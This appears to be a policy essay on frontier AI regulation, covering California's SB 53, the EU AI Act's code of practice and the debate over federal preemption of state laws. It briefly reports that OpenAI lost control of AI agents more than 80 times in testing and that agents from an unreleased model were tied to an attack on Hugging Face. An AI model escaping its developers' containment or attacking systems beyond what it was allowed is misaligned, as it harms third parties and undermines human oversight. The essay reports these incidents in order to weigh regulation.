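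The reporting system also started slowly. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, written early in 2026, says the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official system and was giving developers contact details to use in the meantime. It also says the law doesn't define "discover", even though the 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery. The office's first public summary of incidents isn't due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports it has received.

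Investment figures show no sign that AI developers are leaving California, though opponents of state rules often warn that such rules will drive developers away. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The article says this was about 90% of the national total and also three times what all other states combined received. Those figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing, but even the lower one implies a share of about three quarters.

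This is weaker evidence than it looks. Investors were putting large sums into AI everywhere, so a mild law could have driven some of that money away without anyone noticing. A developer that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would probably still have to obey SB 53, so it has little to gain by moving.

SB 53 doesn't seem to have delayed any major product, as one would expect, since it lets a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model. The best-known delays of 2026 had other causes. A federal export order delayed Anthropic's Fable, and OpenAI's own tests delayed GPT-6.1 Astra.

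### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If a model poses systemic risk, which the act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

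These duties are very general, so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply, while others have to show it in some other way.

The safety chapter goes further than the American state laws. A signatory must define risk levels in advance, state which ones it would accept, and hold back any model that exceeds the accepted levels. It must also send a report on each model, normally by the time of release, to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company still proposes its own limits, but a regulator can question them. As CSIS notes, Europe also covers a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights.

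OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, which still applies to Meta.

For the first year the Commission couldn't penalize anyone under these rules. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, equal to the top SB 53 penalty for 1,500 violations. Developers have until August 2027 to make models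 released before August 2025 comply.

OpenAI reported the July incident to the AI Office. The code requires a signatory to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents on July 20, so that deadline would have been July 25. California's 15-day deadline would have been August 4, if its law applied at all. It's also not entirely clear that European law applied, since its duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. The company reported the incident anyway, which suggests that companies unsure whether a law applies will still report to a regulator that can impose a very large fine.

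But officials have to protect the confidential information that companies send them, so people outside the AI Office have little way to judge whether the report was complete.

Companies have withheld or delayed some AI products in Europe. Meta announced in July 2024 that it would withhold its next models that could handle images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the European Union in February 2025, more than two months after its American release. Both cases came before the duties for general-purpose models began, and Meta's complaint was mostly about privacy law, so we can't use them to measure the effect of the new rules.

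### What one year of evidence is worth

A year is long enough to find out whether companies will publish the required documents and whether a mild law makes them leave, but far too short to find out whether the law prevents catastrophes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a very successful law would cut the annual chance of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would then be 98% without the law and 99% with it. After such a year, someone who began with a 50% belief that the law works should raise it only to about 50.3%.

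Smaller incidents are more informative, and they aren't encouraging. OpenAI says it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and SB 53 didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which came more than six months after the law took effect. But SB 53 doesn't tell developers how to isolate a test, so the attack is a reason to doubt that disclosure is enough, but little reason to doubt stricter rules.

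*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. On that view, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government checks the disclosures. The report acknowledges that California still has to build up its ability to check them and settle basic matters such as how detailed a framework must be. So far, the state has mostly relied on the disclosures without checking them.

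The law's effect is also hard to separate from everything else that happened in 2026. The large developers are subject to both European and Californian rules, and they faced unusual pressure from the White House, so there is no similar company outside the law to compare them with. A better test would be to repeat SaferAI's ratings of the companies' frameworks, which had a median of 18% just before SB 53 took effect. If the median were much higher in 2027 under the same criteria, the laws would be at least part of the reason.

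Even people who usually favor light regulation seem fairly comfortable with existing state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules. The debate is mostly about whether states should be allowed to go further.

### A floor or a ceiling

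A federal law can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. The federal minimum wage is a floor, and many states require employers to pay more. Congress can also mix the two. Since 1967 it has generally barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars but allowed California to seek permission for stricter ones, which other states may then copy. The compromise is workable, though presidents have fought with California over those permissions for years.

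The usual argument for a federal ceiling is that AI developers need uniform rules. A company trains a model once and sells it in every state, so it can't easily build one version for Ohio and another for New York. If one state required a model to refuse certain questions and another required it to answer them, no single model could comply with both laws.

The frontier laws don't conflict in that way. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline as well. If ten more states copied these laws, the developer would have to send much the same report to thirteen offices, which would be irritating but would cost very little compared with a training run. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a report made under a suitable federal rule. Uniformity is therefore a good reason to preempt contradictory rules about how models behave, but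 a fairly weak reason to preempt laws that only duplicate paperwork.

Expertise is a better argument for federal law. Bullock doubts that Illinois could run a complicated auditing program for technology companies in other states, and SB 315 doesn't explicitly let any agency write detailed rules for the auditors. New York's financial regulator has some power to write rules, but Bullock thinks practical and constitutional limits may keep it from using that power rigorously against companies in California. The Commerce Department has decades of experience with this kind of work. Federal officials can also use classified information about weapons, which state officials mostly can't.

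These are reasons to have a federal regulator, but not necessarily to stop states from regulating AI. Bullock himself thought the June draft would do more harm than good because it preempted so much. A state law could be valuable if it covered something the federal regulator had missed, though it would be a nuisance if it added little to a competent federal system.

A California AI rule can change the models people use across the country, which raises a question of fairness because nearly nine in ten Americans can't vote for the state's legislators. The Constitution clearly lets Congress override such a rule, but companies would find it harder to get the courts to strike one down without Congress. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected an interstate commerce challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all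 of the affected farms were in other states. A state AI law that treated local and outside companies alike would have a decent chance of surviving a similar challenge. That may be why the industry wants a federal statute and not only the lawsuits that President Trump ordered in December 2025.

### State experiments and a slow Congress

Supporters of state laws reply that Congress is borrowing from those laws. Bullock found that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. The July bill requires compliance auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and follow accepted practice, a standard that closely matches the language he quotes from Illinois. CSIS describes the states as test beds, where the strictest proposals failed and milder ones became law.

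Comparing states to laboratories is a bit generous, because states are much more useful for testing a law's wording and whether companies can comply with it than for measuring how much it improves safety. Three nearly identical laws don't provide much variation to study. Developers also tend to follow the strictest rule everywhere, so nobody can compare the safety of models in New York with those in Florida. And if a lax state's experiment went wrong, it could harm the other 49.

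Speed is a stronger argument for letting states regulate AI. Newsom signed SB 53 only a year after vetoing SB 1047, while Congress has still passed nothing comparable. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing too. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general urged Congress in November 2025 not to add preemption to a defense bill. They wanted to remain free to address risks as they appeared, especially risks to children.

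Preemption could then freeze the rules at their 2026 level. If regulators learned in 2028 that 72 hours was too slow for reporting an attack by AI agents, New York could shorten its deadline within one legislative session without preemption, but under preemption everyone would have to wait for Congress. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the June draft would turn the floor on state AI laws into a "federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

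But a federal law may be impossible to pass without a ceiling. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and he hasn't signed on to Trahan's November version, which would let states keep stricter rules. If a floor can't get 60 votes in the Senate, states will keep their powers and the country will have no federal verifier, no emergency procedure and no regulator with its own experts. Whether to accept a ceiling therefore depends on how much federal protection comes with it, how many subjects it covers and when it ends.

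### The June draft and the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development included setting training goals, training the model, and deciding before release whether it met safety thresholds. States could still have enforced general laws and regulated what happened after deployment.

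The ban was supposed to make room for federal rules on catastrophes, but it would also have removed state rules on subjects the federal bill hardly touched. Roll Call reports that a document from Trahan's office named the three frontier laws, California's law on disclosing training data and part of another on labeling AI-generated content. Bullock adds a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, a Colorado law on automated decisions and some of California's privacy regulations.

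The draft was also weaker than some of the rules it would have displaced. It gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois will allow only 72 hours. In its favor, the preemption would have ended after three years, along with CAISI's new powers, so the states wouldn't have permanently given up their authority in exchange for a temporary regulator.

Section 9 of the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives is much narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or reporting incidents. The bill's own rules in these areas are about as strict as the states' or stricter, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California could keep its whistleblower protections because they fall outside these areas. A state could apparently still require developers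 to be able to shut their models down. But it couldn't create its own licensing system for catastrophic risks, because the bill counts any outside approval required before release as auditing.

Section 9, however, has no expiry date, and it is unclear what it means by "new" duties. "New" could mean duties that states adopt after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would survive and developers would have to follow both laws. It could also mean duties beyond the federal ones. Under the first reading, it is unclear whether Illinois's audit requirement is new, because the legislature created it in 2026 but no developer has to meet it until 2028.

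The ban on new state reporting duties would also cover companies that the federal rules don't. Dogwood, the invented company that used too little computing power to count as a frontier developer when it distilled a powerful model, wouldn't have to report incidents to the federal government. But the ban applies to incidents involving any AI model, so a state couldn't require Dogwood to report a break-in. Congress could fix this by preempting state duties only for developers that have a matching federal duty.

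States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could sue over some violations of the federal law, after notifying the US attorney general where feasible. If the federal government then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

### A child-safety law that requires retraining

An example shows the difference between the two texts. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer minors a chatbot that encourages self-harm. One developer finds that its filters fail in long conversations and that only retraining the model reliably fixes the problem. The law regulates what the company offers to minors, but the company can obey it only by changing how it develops the model.

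Under the June draft, the state would argue that offering a chatbot is a post-deployment activity, and the developer would answer that the law in effect controls its training. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does as well as how it is worded, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that couldn't walk, and the court held that federal law preempted the ban because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By that reasoning, the child-safety law would be at serious risk of preemption. However, the draft's phrase "specifically regulating" is narrower than the language in the meat case, and it is uncertain how a court would read it.

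Under section 9, the state should win fairly easily. The state's law doesn't require the developer to disclose, audit or report anything about catastrophic risk, so the ban doesn't apply to it. The bill also expressly protects state laws that shield minors from harm caused by using AI, and it mentions content that promotes self-harm.

The clause on minors doesn't include the condition in a nearby clause, which protects state rules on the use of AI only if they don't impose duties on developers about training. A developer's lawyer might still cite that condition, and would have a better argument if the state extended its law to adults, because the state would then lose the protection of the clause on minors. The state would probably still win, because encouraging self-harm is unrelated to the three subjects that section 9 takes away from the states.
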